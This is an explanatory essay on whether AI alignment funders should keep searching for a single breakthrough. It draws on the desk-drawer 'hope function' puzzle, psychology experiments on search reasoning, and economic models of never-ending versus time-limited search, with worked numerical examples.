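# Should AI safety funders ever stop searching for a single alignment breakthrough?

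## Searching for something that may not exist

Alignment research is the effort to make advanced AI systems reliably act as people intend, without unintended harm. Governments, charities and AI companies pay for it, and many of them divide their money among several agendas, which are lines of research that a funder can back or drop. One agenda might draw on computational complexity theory, another on game theory or cognitive science. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, created the Alignment Project, a fund that began in 2025 and that the AI company OpenAI also pays into. The fund awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. OpenAI defended this breadth in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* (2026), arguing that "we do not yet know which approaches will prove most durable".

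Suppose instead that a funder believes at most one of the available agendas will work, and quite possibly none will. Several have already failed. If one of the agendas will work, each failure leaves fewer candidates, so the next attempt should have a better chance than the last. But each failure is also a reason to suspect that none of them will work. Both points are right, and a puzzle about a missing letter shows how they fit together.

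### The letter in the desk

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) pose this puzzle in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*. Someone is looking for an important letter. An assistant puts letters in the desk 80% of the time and somewhere else the other 20%. The desk has eight drawers, and a letter in the desk is equally likely to be in any of them. The searcher checks the drawers thoroughly, one at a time, and has not found the letter yet. How likely is it now that the letter is in the desk, and how likely is it that the letter is in the next drawer?

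The 80% is a prior probability, or prior, which is the searcher's degree of belief before any evidence comes in. The posterior is the degree of belief that the evidence then warrants. By Bayes' rule, the posterior equals the prior multiplied by the probability of seeing this evidence if the belief is true, divided by the probability of seeing it at all.

Suppose i drawers have turned out empty. If the letter is in the desk, the chance of that result is (8 − i)/8, because the letter must be in one of the drawers still shut. If the letter is elsewhere, the result was certain. So the posterior probability that the letter is in the desk is

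0.8 × (8 − i)/8 ÷ [0.8 × (8 − i)/8 + 0.2 × 1] = (8 − i)/(10 − i).

This is the long-run hope, the probability, after the failures so far, that the thing sought is anywhere in the search area. Each of the 8 − i unopened drawers is equally likely to contain it, so dividing the long-run hope by 8 − i gives the short-run hope, which is the probability of 1/(10 − i) that the next drawer is the right one.

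| Empty drawers so far (i) | Long-run hope (somewhere in the desk) | Short-run hope (in the next drawer) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8/10 = 80% | 1/10 = 10% |
| 4 | 4/6 = 67% | 1/6 = 17% |
| 7 | 1/3 = 33% | 1/3 = 33% |

With each empty drawer, the probability that the object is somewhere in the desk falls, while the probability that it is in the next drawer rises. The two are equal when only one drawer is left to search.

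The solution in Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes*, a web page about the same puzzle, explains why by adding two imaginary locked drawers, which stand for everywhere else the letter could be. The letter is then certain to be in one of ten drawers, each with a 10% chance at the start. When the searcher finds a drawer empty, its share of the probability spreads evenly over all the remaining drawers, including the locked pair, so the next drawer becomes more likely to hold the letter. But the searcher can open only the real drawers. The two locked ones remain while the total shrinks, so their combined share grows from two in ten to two in six after four empty drawers, and to two in three after seven.

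The same reasoning works for any number of places n and any prior p. Fanshawe (2015), in *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability*, derived the general formula for long-run hope after i failures, (n − i)p/(n − ip). Dividing by the n − i places left gives a short-run hope of p/(n − ip). How much short-run hope rises with each failure depends heavily on p. Falk and colleagues mention Sherlock Holmes, who is sure that one of six plaster busts of Napoleon hides a pearl. For Holmes p is 1, so long-run hope stays at 1 and short-run hope rises to certainty at the sixth bust. With eight places and a prior of 10%, seven failures raise short-run hope only from 1.25% to 1.37%, while long-run hope drops from 10% to the same 1.37%. So if a funder thinks success unlikely from the outset, ruling out some approaches barely raises the chance that the next one will work.

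Before the search begins, each drawer has the same 10% chance of holding the letter, so the rise is no reason to start with the later drawers. The chance rises only after other drawers have been opened and found empty, and only if the searcher keeps track of them. If a forgetful searcher picks a drawer at random each time, including drawers already opened, both hopes fall. After seven failures, the long-run hope that the letter is in the desk is about 61%, and the short-run hope of finding it in the next drawer has fallen from 10% to under 8%.

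### What a look is worth

Falk and colleagues point out that whether to keep searching depends on costs and benefits as well as probabilities. Say the letter is worth £100 and each drawer costs £15 to open. The first look alone is a bad bet, because a 10% chance of £100 is worth only £10. But it is just worth planning to search until the letter turns up or every drawer is open. That plan succeeds 80% of the time, which is worth £80, and takes 5.2 looks on average, which cost £78. The later looks make up for the early losses because after four empty drawers, the next look is worth almost £17, more than the £15 it costs.

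The example is artificial, and the £2 margin might vanish if the searcher discounts later payoffs. Still, it shows why neither hope is enough alone. Short-run hope determines what the next look is worth in itself, but a failed look also changes the value of every later look.

### How people judge a fruitless search

A funder who has never seen the formulas must rely on intuition, which Falk and colleagues found unreliable. They gave the desk problem to 61 students in Massachusetts, 36 psychology undergraduates and 25 students in their last years of high school. They also used a second problem with the same structure, in which tourists wait at a bus stop at 11:30 at night, knowing that 60% of the city's routes still run at that hour. If their route is still running, the bus is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute intervals before midnight. Each student answered one question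 about the desk and one about the bus, with one of the two concerning the long run and the other the short run. For one question students had to give numbers, and for the other they had to say only whether the probability had gone up, gone down or stayed the same.

Of the 61 respondents, 35 said long-run hope falls and 27 said short-run hope rises. Only 12 got both directions right, and nobody gave a correct set of numbers for either question. Seven said both fall, which is the natural mistake for a discouraged funder who assumes that if the whole search looks worse, the next attempt must too.

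About two thirds of the 122 responses wrongly held one probability constant. In 43 of them, it was long-run hope. On this view, a letter that was 80% likely to be in the desk at the start is still 80% likely to be there after seven empty drawers, so the eighth has an 80% chance of holding it. One student wrote that the probability "is 80%, and that's it!" Another 38 held short-run hope constant. On this view, each drawer has a 10% chance whatever happens to the others, so long-run hope falls by ten points with each empty drawer and is 10% when one drawer is left. The right answer at that stage is 33% for both. Falk and colleagues suspect that many students thought probability was a fixed property of the desk, like its colour, when it depends on what the searcher knows. Some seemed to be guarding against the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of losses at roulette makes a win more likely.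 That caution is right for roulette because the spins are independent, but the drawers are not, since only one can hold the letter.

The two errors have opposite effects on spending. After seven failures, a funder who holds long-run hope constant would pay up to £80 to open the last drawer, although the look is worth only £33. This funder is willing to pay the most when the evidence against the whole search is strongest. A funder who holds short-run hope constant values every look at £10. At a price of £15, this funder never begins, and would refuse to open the last drawer even if somebody else had already paid to open the other seven. Alignment funders who made the first error would seem loyal to a shrinking list of agendas, while those who made the second would seem prudent.

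One student outside the main group had solved both problems by counting two "other" locations in addition to the eight drawers. The researchers used that idea in a new version, which showed a desk with ten drawers, two of them locked. The change helped, and 18 of 54 new participants answered correctly. In a further survey at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, 48 of 109 students got the long-run numbers right and 73 got the short-run numbers right. The researchers then gave both groups the bus problem, and none of the 163 people solved it, though many had just solved the matching drawer problem.

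Falk and colleagues offer a plausible reason. The tourists doubt whether the bus runs at all, and no stretch of time after midnight naturally represents "this route has stopped for the night". A funder's doubt is similar, because there is no place to look that represents "none of these agendas will work". The funder therefore has to add the locked drawers deliberately to represent that possibility.

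In *Waiting for the bus*, Teigen and Keren (2007) found a similar difficulty with 16 versions of another bus puzzle. A bus leaves early on 10% of days and runs more than ten minutes late on another 10%. A passenger who arrives on time and waits ten minutes without seeing it has a 50% chance of still catching it, since only those two equally likely cases remain. Most people said 10% or 90%. In all these experiments, however, participants only stated probabilities, and commenters on *Hope function*, a LessWrong forum post, doubted that people would bet accordingly. Someone standing at the stop at 11:59 would probably not bet on the bus at even odds. The objection has some force, but a funder who must write a case for a grant is more like the students writing down probabilities than a passenger waiting at the stop.

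Fanshawe reanalysed two studies of how long experienced radiologists search chest images for lesions. They spent 8 to 10 seconds on a normal image when told that 30% of the images were abnormal, and 17 to 18 seconds when told that 73% were. Fanshawe calculated that these times are consistent with radiologists stopping once their belief that a lesion is present falls just below 20%. The calculation assumes that they update by Bayes' rule, all stop at the same threshold and search at a steady rate, so the fit doesn't prove that radiologists follow this rule. A threshold like this is based on long-run hope, and it can lead a funder to stop too early. Someone who gave up on the £15 desk when long-run hope fell below 40% would leave the last drawer unopened, even though its contents had an expected value of £33.

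### From drawers to agendas

Economists have modeled research in the same way. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2024) introduces its model with the example of malaria. After Alphonse Laveran discovered in 1880 that a parasite causes the disease, researchers had to find out whether it passed from person to person through soil, water, birds or mosquitoes. The answer was mosquitoes. Failing to find the parasite in soil might suggest that the available methods could not detect it at all, which would make a test on water less likely to succeed. But if the methods did work and the parasite lived in only one of these places, the same failure would make water more likely. The example involves the same two hopes but adds a difference in cost, because testing soil is cheap and dissecting living hosts is expensive.

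Their model has terms for each part of the desk problem, and each has a rough counterpart in alignment funding.

| In the desk | In the model | In alignment funding |
|---|---|---|
| A drawer | A project, one place where the breakthrough might lie | An agenda |
| A look inside | Examining the project | Funding the agenda until it works or proves a dead end |
| The effort of looking | The project's cost, which differs from project to project | Salaries, computing time, the funder's own staff |
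| A spell of searching | A period | A round: one cycle of funding agendas, seeing the results and deciding again |
| The letter is in the desk | The breakthrough is feasible, with prior probability p | At least one available agenda would produce it |
| Finding the letter | Success, worth a prize v | A method that aligns advanced AI, valued in the same units as research costs |

The searcher in this model can examine many projects or only a few in one period. The searcher values a payoff one period later at a fraction δ (the discount factor) of the same payoff now.

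Actual grants fit the table only loosely. The Alignment Project's grants ran from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000, but a grant doesn't correspond to a single look, because several of the 60 projects may belong to one agenda, and an agenda may need many grants before anyone can tell whether it works. Funding rounds are also irregular. When the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the first grants in February 2026, a second round was due that summer, but the institute now thinks a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. Open Philanthropy planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months through *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025).

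That funder, since renamed Coefficient Giving, has also made a much larger bet of $160 million on Resolution, a new organisation under the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes this as its largest AI safety grant ever. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* gives two aims: to speed progress towards alignment that people can trust with more confidence, or else "to find evidence and obstacles showing why alignment is hard". Searching the desk has no equivalent of the second aim. An empty drawer makes it less likely that the letter is in the desk only by ruling out one place, whereas an obstacle common to many agendas would be direct evidence that the letter is in a locked drawer, and could lower both hopes at once.

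The prior is an even weaker point. The desk's owner can base it on long experience of the assistant's habits, but funders have no set of past attempts to align AI from which to estimate a success rate. Any value of p is therefore a judgement, and the choice matters, as the comparison of priors of 80% and 10% showed. The desk example also assumes that searching the right place always finds the letter, but few research programmes would be certain to find a breakthrough that exists. Unequal probabilities between places are less of a problem. Fanshawe shows that the long-run formula still holds if the searcher starts with the likeliest places and weights each place searched by its probability.

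People disagree about when a funder should stop such a search. Benkert and Letina proved that, under certain assumptions about costs, a search worth starting should continue until it succeeds, even though it may never succeed. In other models, repeated failure makes the searcher steadily more pessimistic about a project until stopping is best, and the decision analysts McCardle, Tsetlin and Winkler suggest setting an "alarm clock" to ensure the search ends on time. If alignment will instead come from many partial advances and continuing work, there is no single breakthrough to find.

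## The case for never stopping

A search can remain worth continuing after any number of failures, provided the searcher can keep making it smaller. Benkert and Letina proved this for research in which at most one project works, in a four-page paper in the *Journal of Industrial Economics*. Their argument needs little more than the chance that the next project works, the chance that any remaining project works, and the cost of each project.

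In their malaria example, Ronald Ross, an army surgeon in India, did much of the searching. He examined several thousand mosquitoes from malarial districts without success, according to *History of the discovery of the malaria parasites and their vectors* (Cox, 2010). The common grey mosquitoes never contained the human parasite, but on 20 August 1897 Ross found it in a rarer kind with dappled wings that had fed on a patient. Italian scientists completed the proof for human malaria the following year.

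An adviser judging by the first few thousand dissections might have told Ross to give up, but each failure with the grey mosquitoes made the other kinds more likely candidates. Ross also later used the grey mosquitoes to work out the life cycle of a related parasite in birds. In Benkert and Letina's model, by contrast, a wrong project yields only the knowledge that it is wrong.

### The model

Benkert and Letina arrange all the projects on a line from cheapest to most expensive, numbered from 0 up to, but not including, 1. The stretch from 0 to 0.3, for example, holds the cheapest 30%. The cost curve c(j) gives what it would cost to examine all the projects if each were as expensive as project j, and the cost of examining a stretch is the area under the curve along it. The curve has no jumps, always rises, and grows without limit as j approaches 1, so some projects cost too much to examine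 however rich the funder is.

The breakthrough is feasible with probability p. If it is feasible, exactly one project leads to it, and that project is equally likely to be anywhere on the line. In each round, the funder chooses any set of projects and pays for all of them before seeing their results. The discount factor δ applies to both later costs and the prize v.

The line of projects comes from *The road not taken* (Letina, 2016), which studies how mergers affect the variety of research that competing firms pursue. Those firms choose their projects once, whereas Benkert and Letina model a single searcher who can choose again after every failure.

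Suppose that the funder has examined the cheapest share l of the projects and all of them have failed. Long-run hope follows the same formula as in the desk, written for shares instead of drawers:

long-run hope = p(1 − l)/(1 − pl).

Dividing by the share still unexamined, 1 − l, gives the short-run hope per unit of the line, which is p/(1 − pl). Multiplying that by the prize gives the worth of the next thin slice of projects, in the same units as its cost:

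value of the next slice = pv/(1 − pl).

This value starts at pv and rises with every failure, towards pv/(1 − p), just as short-run hope rose in the desk.

The main result, Proposition 1, is that the funder's best plan is either never to search or to examine some projects in every round until one succeeds. A plan that stops after a fixed number of failed rounds therefore cannot be best.

It follows that for any search worth starting, the probability that the funder is still searching is above 1 − p in every round, however late, because the search never ends if no project works. Benkert and Letina contrast this with older search models, such as those of a worker waiting for a good enough job offer. The worker's rule may set no final date, but an acceptable offer eventually arrives, so the probability that the worker is still looking shrinks to zero.

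Benkert and Letina also give a sufficient condition for searching to be worthwhile, pv > c(0), which means that a slice of the very cheapest projects is worth more than it costs. A search can be worth starting even when this condition fails, as in the example of the desk with £15 drawers.

### Why no round can be the last

The first step of the proof is to show that the best plan examines projects in order from cheapest to most expensive. Suppose a funder examines one stretch of projects and never examines an equally long stretch that is cheaper. Swapping the two lowers the cost without changing the chance of success or the funder's beliefs after a failure. Now suppose the funder examines both stretches, the expensive one first. Swapping them delays the larger cost, and later costs count for less. The best plan can therefore be described completely by a list of cut-offs, where l₁ is the share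 of projects examined by the end of round 1, l₂ is the share examined by the end of round 2, and so on.

Next, Benkert and Letina rule out pauses. If a funder plans to skip a round and search later, the later search must be worth something, or the funder would drop it. Waiting a round multiplies that value by δ, and the funder learns nothing from it, so the funder would do better to move everything after the pause one round earlier.

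That leaves only the choice between never searching, searching until some final round T, and searching until success. Suppose that T really is the final round. Since nothing comes afterwards, the funder should go on adding projects up to the marginal agenda, the last one worth funding, whose expected gain just equals its cost. At the start of round T the failures cover the share l at the end of round T − 1, so the final cut-off satisfies

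c(l_T) = pv/(1 − p·l_{T−1}).

The right-hand side is finite and costs rise without limit, so some projects are still unexamined when round T ends. If round T fails, the share of projects that have failed rises to l_T, and the next slice is worth pv/(1 − p·l_T), which is more than c(l_T). Because the cost curve has no jumps, projects just beyond the cut-off cost barely more than c(l_T). A thin enough slice of them is therefore worth examining, so round T is not the last. The same reasoning rules out any other choice of T.

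A project can be too expensive in one round and worth its price in the next, even if the only news in between is that the cheaper projects failed. Projects in the same round run side by side, so the funder has to value the marginal agenda without knowing whether the cheaper ones will work. If one of them does, the money spent on the marginal agenda is wasted. Once the cheaper ones have all failed, that risk is gone. The funder is then more optimistic about what remains of the search, though not about the search as a whole.

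### Similar searches that end

Other economists have studied very similar searches that always finish. *Shipwrecks and treasure hunters* (de Roos, Matros and colleagues, 2018) starts from wrecks like the San José, a Spanish galleon that sank off Colombia in 1708 and that the Colombian government said it had located in 2015. In the paper's model, the treasure is certainly somewhere in the search area, and every part of the area costs the same to search. As the unsearched area shrinks, the next part becomes more likely to hold the treasure but costs no more to search, so a searcher who begins will finish.

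Patience lengthens this search but doesn't make it endless. De Roos and colleagues assume that searching the whole area would cost no more than the treasure is worth. A lone searcher with a discount factor of 0.4 then takes at most two rounds, while one with a discount factor of 0.9 may take up to five. The patient searcher covers less in each round because it may find the treasure before it has to pay for later rounds. Two rivals never take more than three rounds, however patient they are, because each fears the other will find the treasure first.

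*Duplicative search* (Matros and Smirnov, 2016) also considers an island that may hold no treasure, which it models by adding ground that is out of bounds, like the locked drawers. Rivals who can coordinate still search until they have found the treasure or covered everything within reach. The paper reaches a similar conclusion for several islands with different odds of holding the treasure. The rivals exhaust the most promising island, move on to the next and finish in a limited number of rounds.

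These searchers have no reason to leave anything unexamined. Benkert and Letina's funder, by contrast, always has projects left over, because the projects furthest along the line are always too expensive, and a few of the remaining projects become worth funding after each failure. The proof would still hold if every agenda had the same price but later ones were less and less likely to work, because the cost of each percentage point of success would rise in the same way.

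Rising costs would not be enough to justify never stopping if the funder learned nothing about the other projects from each failure. Benkert and Letina cite a 1979 model by the economist Martin Weitzman, in which a searcher chooses among boxes that differ in cost and promise. Opening one box tells the searcher nothing about the others, so the searcher opens the promising ones and then stops. If alignment worked this way, the failure of one agenda would leave the others exactly as promising as before. A funder who believed this would have no reason to return to an agenda they had judged too expensive.

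In Matros and Smirnov's model of two rivals searching an island for treasure, there is one case where the search can go on for any number of rounds. Neither rival can tell where the other will look, so they sometimes search the same ground and never cover the whole island. They also search so much that their costs use up the entire expected value of the treasure. Alignment funders who keep their plans from each other could prolong a search in the same way, and its length would not show that it was worthwhile.

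Whether the search should be endless therefore depends on features of the problem. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026), too, a problem-solver never stops devising new approaches if hard problems are merely slow to solve, but stops after a finite number if hard problems are impossible.

### A worked example

Benkert and Letina give no numerical example, so the one here is an original calculation from their model, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The prior p is 0.5, the prize v is 100, and the cost curve is c(j) = 10/(1 − j). Costs start at 10, reach 20 halfway along the line and 100 at the 90% mark. The search is worth starting because pv, which is 50, exceeds c(0), which is 10.

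Take a funder who treats every round as if it were the last, and so applies the rule for a final round each time. With nothing yet examined, a slice is worth 50. The funder examines every project with a cost below 50, which is the cheapest 80%. If they all fail, the next slice is worth 50/(1 − 0.5 × 0.8), or about 83, and the cut-off moves up to 88%. The search continues like this:

| Round | Projects examined in the round | Examined so far | Cost of the round | Long-run hope if the round fails |
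|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 16.1 | 16.7% |
| 2 | 8% | 88% | 5.1 | 10.7% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 88.8% | 0.7 | 10.1% |
| 4 | 0.08% | 88.88% | 0.07 | 10.0% |

Each round covers a tenth as many projects as the one before. The funder never stops, but examines at most 8/9 of the projects and spends at most 22 in total. The chance of eventual success is half of 8/9, or 44%. If the search keeps failing, the probability that a breakthrough exists falls toward 10%.

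In the other 56% of cases, the search goes on forever. There is a 50% probability that no project works, and a nearly 6% probability that the breakthrough is feasible but lies among the most expensive ninth of the projects, where the funder will never look.

### The ceiling

The limit of 8/9 is a ceiling on the search, and an equation gives its position. At the ceiling, the next slice is worth exactly what it costs, even though every cheaper project has already failed. Writing l* for the share examined at that point,

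c(l*) = pv/(1 − p·l*).

With the numbers above, this becomes 10/(1 − l*) = 50/(1 − 0.5·l*). Multiplying out gives 10 − 5l* = 50 − 50l*, so l* = 40/45 = 8/9.

The ceiling also shows why the search takes endless rounds. A funder who could examine projects one at a time and see each result at once would work along the line in order of cost and stop at exactly 8/9. The delay between paying for projects and learning their results prevents this. In each round the funder has to stop short of the ceiling, because the projects just below the ceiling are worth their price only if all the others fail. When the others do fail, a small gap remains, and the next round again covers only part of it.

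The largest share of projects a funder will examine depends on the prior, p. If p is 0.2 instead of 0.5, the funder never examines more than 56% of the projects and has an 11% chance of success. If p is 0.1, pv is only 10, which is no more than the cost of the cheapest project, so the funder never starts. Proposition 1 applies both to a funder whose p is 0.5 and to one whose p is 0.1, so the two can accept it and still disagree about whether to spend anything.

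### What patience changes

A funder who treats every round as the last is short-sighted. One who looks ahead will examine less at first, since an early success would save the cost of the expensive projects. To find the best plan, compare examining the marginal slice in round t with leaving it until round t + 1. The funder should be indifferent between the two, which gives the condition

pv − (1 − p·l_{t−1})·c(l_t) = δ × [pv − (1 − p·l_t)·c(l_t) − p·C_{t+1}],

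where C_{t+1} is the cost of everything else planned for the next round. The left-hand side is the expected gain from examining the slice now, as seen from the start of the search. The slice may contain the breakthrough, and the funder pays for it only if all the earlier rounds have failed. The right-hand side is the gain from waiting. Waiting has the advantage that the funder pays for the slice only if round t fails too. It has the disadvantages that the prize comes later and that a success in the slice comes too late to save the rest of the next round's bill.

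As the search approaches its ceiling, the cut-offs stop moving and C_{t+1} goes to zero. The two sides then contain the same expression, pv − (1 − p·l*)·c(l*), once on its own and once multiplied by the discount factor δ. They can be equal only if that expression is zero, which is the equation for the ceiling again and does not involve δ. As long as that equation has a single solution, as it does here, a patient funder and an impatient one have the same ceiling, the same maximum bill and the same chance of eventual success, and differ only in how fast they approach the ceiling.

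| Round | Treats each round as the last | Looks ahead, δ = 0.9 | Looks ahead, δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 55% | 46% |
| 2 | 8% | 21% | 22% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 8% | 11% |
| 4 | 0.08% | 3% | 5% |
| 5 | 0.008% | 1% | 3% |
| Ceiling | 88.9% | 88.9% | 88.9% |

This is tapering, in which the funder spends less each round without ever stopping altogether. Late in the search, each round covers a fixed fraction r of what the previous round covered. In this example, r is the smaller solution of

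δr² − [10(1 − δ) + 2δ]r + 1 = 0.

It is about 0.41 when δ is 0.9 and 0.53 when δ is 0.95. When δ is zero, meaning the funder cares nothing about later rounds, it is one tenth, as in the earlier table.

Looking ahead has some value: at a discount factor of 0.9, the best plan has an expected value of 26.3, compared with 24.8 for the funder who treats every round as the last. But all the rounds after the third together contribute only about 0.3, or roughly 1% of the total. Stopping after three failed rounds would be a mistake by the standards of the theorem, but a very small one. If the funder had to pay an overhead in every active round, however little is searched, that cost could easily be larger than the gain from those late rounds.

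### How long forever is

People who work on alignment often think the prize is enormous compared with the cost of research. Raising v from 100 to 10,000 in the example moves the ceiling from 88.9% to 99.9% of the projects, while the maximum bill rises only from 22 to about 69. The funder is then willing to keep looking until long-run hope has fallen to 0.1%.

With the larger prize, however, nearly all of the search happens in the first round. The funder who treats each round as the last now examines 99.8% of the projects in that round, and even the one who looks ahead with a discount factor of 0.9 examines about 99%. Delaying a prize this large loses so much value that it makes sense to fund nearly everything at once and accept that most of it will prove unnecessary. For someone who believes the stakes are this high, the model is mainly an argument for funding many agendas early, since later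 rounds hardly matter.

Total spending is finite whatever the cost curve. The next slice is never worth more than pv/(1 − p), so a funder never gains by examining projects that cost more than that, and the projects below that price have a finite total cost. If the search continues for endless rounds, the amount spent per round must therefore shrink towards zero. "Forever" in the theorem refers to the number of rounds, so the theorem does not support a permanent budget.

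The amounts soon become negligible. In the plan with v = 100 and a discount factor of 0.9, the tenth round costs about a six-hundredth of the first. A fund that opened with £27 million, as the Alignment Project did, would by then be spending about £45,000, less than the Alignment Project's smallest grant.

Real agendas cannot be divided into arbitrarily thin slices, and this alone is enough to end the search. Suppose the line in the example consists of 100 separate agendas, each equally likely to contain the breakthrough and each priced at the cost of its stretch. The funder who treats every round as the last examines 80 of them, then 8, then 1. The next agenda is then worth 0.90 but costs 0.95, and the rest are worse bets, so the search stops for good after the third round. Benkert and Letina's proof requires a slice thin enough to cost hardly more than the last one, which 100 separate agendas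 do not provide.

This objection weakens the claim that funders should never stop more than it weakens the reasoning behind it. The funder with 100 agendas was still right to go back after the first 80 had failed, and again after 88, because each time the failures meant that an agenda that had been too expensive was now worth funding.

### Advice to people who want to end a search

Benkert and Letina address their conclusions to outsiders who decide whether someone else's research should continue. They think the "alarm clock" that McCardle, Tsetlin and Winkler recommend "may be short-sighted". After a long run of failures, a researcher who seems to outsiders unwilling to admit defeat may have noticed that the failures made the remaining projects more promising, and may already have cut the search back to match.

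They also think that arguments about whether research lasts too long or stops too soon overlook the possibility that a search can keep shrinking for as long as it continues. They recommend tracking the intensity of research over time as well as whether it is still going on. They limit this advice to fields where one project's failure is informative about the others and where researchers can adjust how much they do. They would argue that most research is like this.

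Alignment research probably meets the second condition, since funders can make smaller grants. The first is harder to judge. Unlike an empty drawer, a failed agenda could reveal an obstacle common to many agendas, which could make the remaining ones less promising and remove the argument for going back to them.

The model's searcher pays for the whole search and collects the prize, so a decision to continue is good evidence that continuing is worthwhile. But a typical grant-holder lives on the grant and has a reason to continue whatever the odds. Their persistence is therefore weaker evidence, and a funder has to look at the plan itself.

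In the model, a researcher who follows the best plan and has had a series of failures has finished with the cheap projects, is turning to more expensive ones and is asking for less money than before. Benkert and Letina's theorem does not support requests for the same budget every year to pursue agendas much like those that have already failed. Before closing a programme, a funder could ask the researchers what they would examine next with a tenth of the money, and why the earlier failures have made it more promising.

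## The case for setting a stopping time

When a funder has only one project, each month without success makes it less likely that the project will ever work, and so less likely that it will succeed in the next month. There is no other project whose chances rise in response. The funder can therefore work out how long to wait before spending anything. This gives the funder a stopping rule, a decision made in advance about which results or how much time will end the search.

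### One project

Suppose that only one project could produce the breakthrough, and that the breakthrough is feasible with probability p. If it is feasible, success arrives at a constant rate λ, so the chance of success in any short period of dt years is λ × dt, however long the work has already taken. The work costs k a year, and success is worth v.

To find out what a long silence means, divide t years into n equal spells. If the breakthrough is feasible, the chance that all n spells pass without success is (1 − λt/n)^n, which approaches e^(−λt) as the spells get shorter. If it is not feasible, silence is certain. Bayes' rule then gives the belief that the breakthrough is feasible after t years without success:

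belief = p·e^(−λt) / (p·e^(−λt) + 1 − p).

The next spell costs k × dt and wins the prize with probability belief × λ × dt. The funder should therefore stop when

belief × λ × v = k.

A spell of searching is worthwhile only if its own expected benefit exceeds its cost, because a failure makes every later spell less promising. In the desk search, a look that was a bad bet on its own could still be worthwhile, because its failure improved the prospects of later looks. Discounting doesn't change the stopping point, because the cost and the possible prize of a short spell come at almost the same time.

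Say p is 0.3, λ is 0.5 a year, v is 100 and k is 5 a year. The funder should stop when the belief reaches 5/(0.5 × 100), or 10%. At the start the odds that the breakthrough is feasible are 3 to 7, and at the stopping point they are 1 to 9, which is 3.86 times lower. The odds shrink by a factor of e^(−λt), so this takes ln(3.86)/0.5, or about 2.7 years. In general, the stopping time is

T = (1/λ) × ln[ p/(1 − p) × (λv − k)/k ].

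The table compares this plan with stopping earlier or later, leaving out discounting.

| Stop after | Belief at that point | Chance of success by then | Expected cost | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 21% | 12% | 4.7 | 7.1 |
| 2 years | 14% | 19% | 8.9 | 10.1 |
| 2.7 years | 10% | 22% | 11.7 | 10.6 |
| 5 years | 3% | 28% | 20.3 | 7.3 |
| 10 years | 0.3% | 30% | 38.0 | −8.2 |

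A funder who follows this rule will abandon about a quarter of the projects that would have worked. Stopping a year early or a year late loses little, about 1.0 and 0.7 respectively. But a funder who stops too early can lose at most the 10.6 that the project was worth, while one who continues after success has become very unlikely loses about 3.5 with every further year, without limit.

A larger prize delays the stopping time but never removes it. If v is 10,000 instead of 100, the funder should stop after about 12 years. Shrinking the project doesn't remove it either, at least if the chance of success is proportional to spending. Halving the budget would halve both λ and k, so the funder should still stop when its belief falls to 10%. Tapering therefore cannot prolong a search of one project as it does Benkert and Letina's search of many.

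Results may also take time to appear. Klein, Marlats and Menager (2026) model a funding agency that sees the outcome of each investment only after a fixed delay. The agency still grows more pessimistic as long as no success comes. But if the delay is a year, the lack of success during the first year is no evidence, and a funder who counted from the day of the grant would give up too soon.

### When the alternative is another project

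So far the funder has compared the project with doing nothing, but most funders who drop a project want to back another. McCardle, Tsetlin and Winkler (2018), in *When to Abandon a Research Project and Search for a New One*, asked how long to keep working on a project when the only alternative is to search for a new one. Continuing preserves the chance that the current project will succeed but delays the next one.

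They found that it is best to wait longer before stopping a project that had a better chance at the outset. Waiting longer is also best when later payoffs lose value quickly, because the next project's rewards are further away, and when doomed projects tend to fail openly, because silence is then less worrying. It is best to stop sooner when new projects turn up quickly or when projects that work do so quickly.

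Some of these factors matter much more than others. *When to Abandon an Unresolved Project*, the researchers' own summary in INSEAD Knowledge, describes the stopping time as insensitive to the probability of success when that probability is below about 50%. A fairly accurate estimate of the stopping time requires only the rates at which new projects and success arrive.

A simpler calculation shows how the chance of success can matter so little, odd as that seems. It was devised for this report's subject and does not come from their paper.

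Suppose that the supply of projects never runs out, that each works with the same probability p whatever happened to the others, and that finding a new one takes 1/μ years on average. The funder gives each project up to T years and wants the first success as early as possible. One attempt, including the search for the project, lasts on average 1/μ + (1 − p)T + p(1 − e^(−λT))/λ years and succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−λT)). Dividing the first by the second gives the expected wait for a success:

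1/λ + [1/μ + (1 − p)T] / [p(1 − e^(−λT))].

The p in the denominator makes the wait longer or shorter for every choice of T alike, so it has no effect on which T is best. Only the 1 − p in the numerator matters, and the best T satisfies

e^(λT) − 1 − λT = λ / [μ(1 − p)].

As p rises from almost 0 to 50%, 1 − p only falls from almost 1 to 0.5. The results below use λ = 0.5 a year.

| Chance that a project works (p) | Average time to find a new one | Stop after | Belief at that point |
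|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 year | 1.7 years | 0.4% |
| 10% | 1 year | 1.8 years | 4% |
| 30% | 1 year | 2.0 years | 14% |
| 50% | 1 year | 2.3 years | 24% |
| 90% | 1 year | 4.2 years | 53% |
| 30% | 3 months | 1.1 years | 20% |
| 30% | 4 years | 3.4 years | 7% |

A low p counts against the current project and the next one about equally, so it hardly changes the comparison between them. This is useful to alignment funders, who can only guess at p. Two funders who put it at 1% and 30% could still agree to review a project after about two years, although they would hold very different beliefs by then. They would still have to agree on λ, which is also a judgement, because nobody knows how long a successful alignment agenda takes.

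The calculation depends on the next project being as promising as the current one was at the start. A funder who suspects that all the agendas share an obstacle cannot assume this and has to consider leaving the field, as in Wu's model of problems that may be impossible. If the supply of unrelated projects is endless, the funder keeps replacing abandoned projects with new ones, and eventually one works.

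### The alarm clock

In these models, a funder whose search has not yet succeeded learns only that time has passed without success. The funder can allow for that on the first day, and so can write the stopping date into the grant. McCardle and colleagues call such a date an "alarm clock". Benkert and Letina report that McCardle and colleagues also observed that searches in practice often last longer than seems best.

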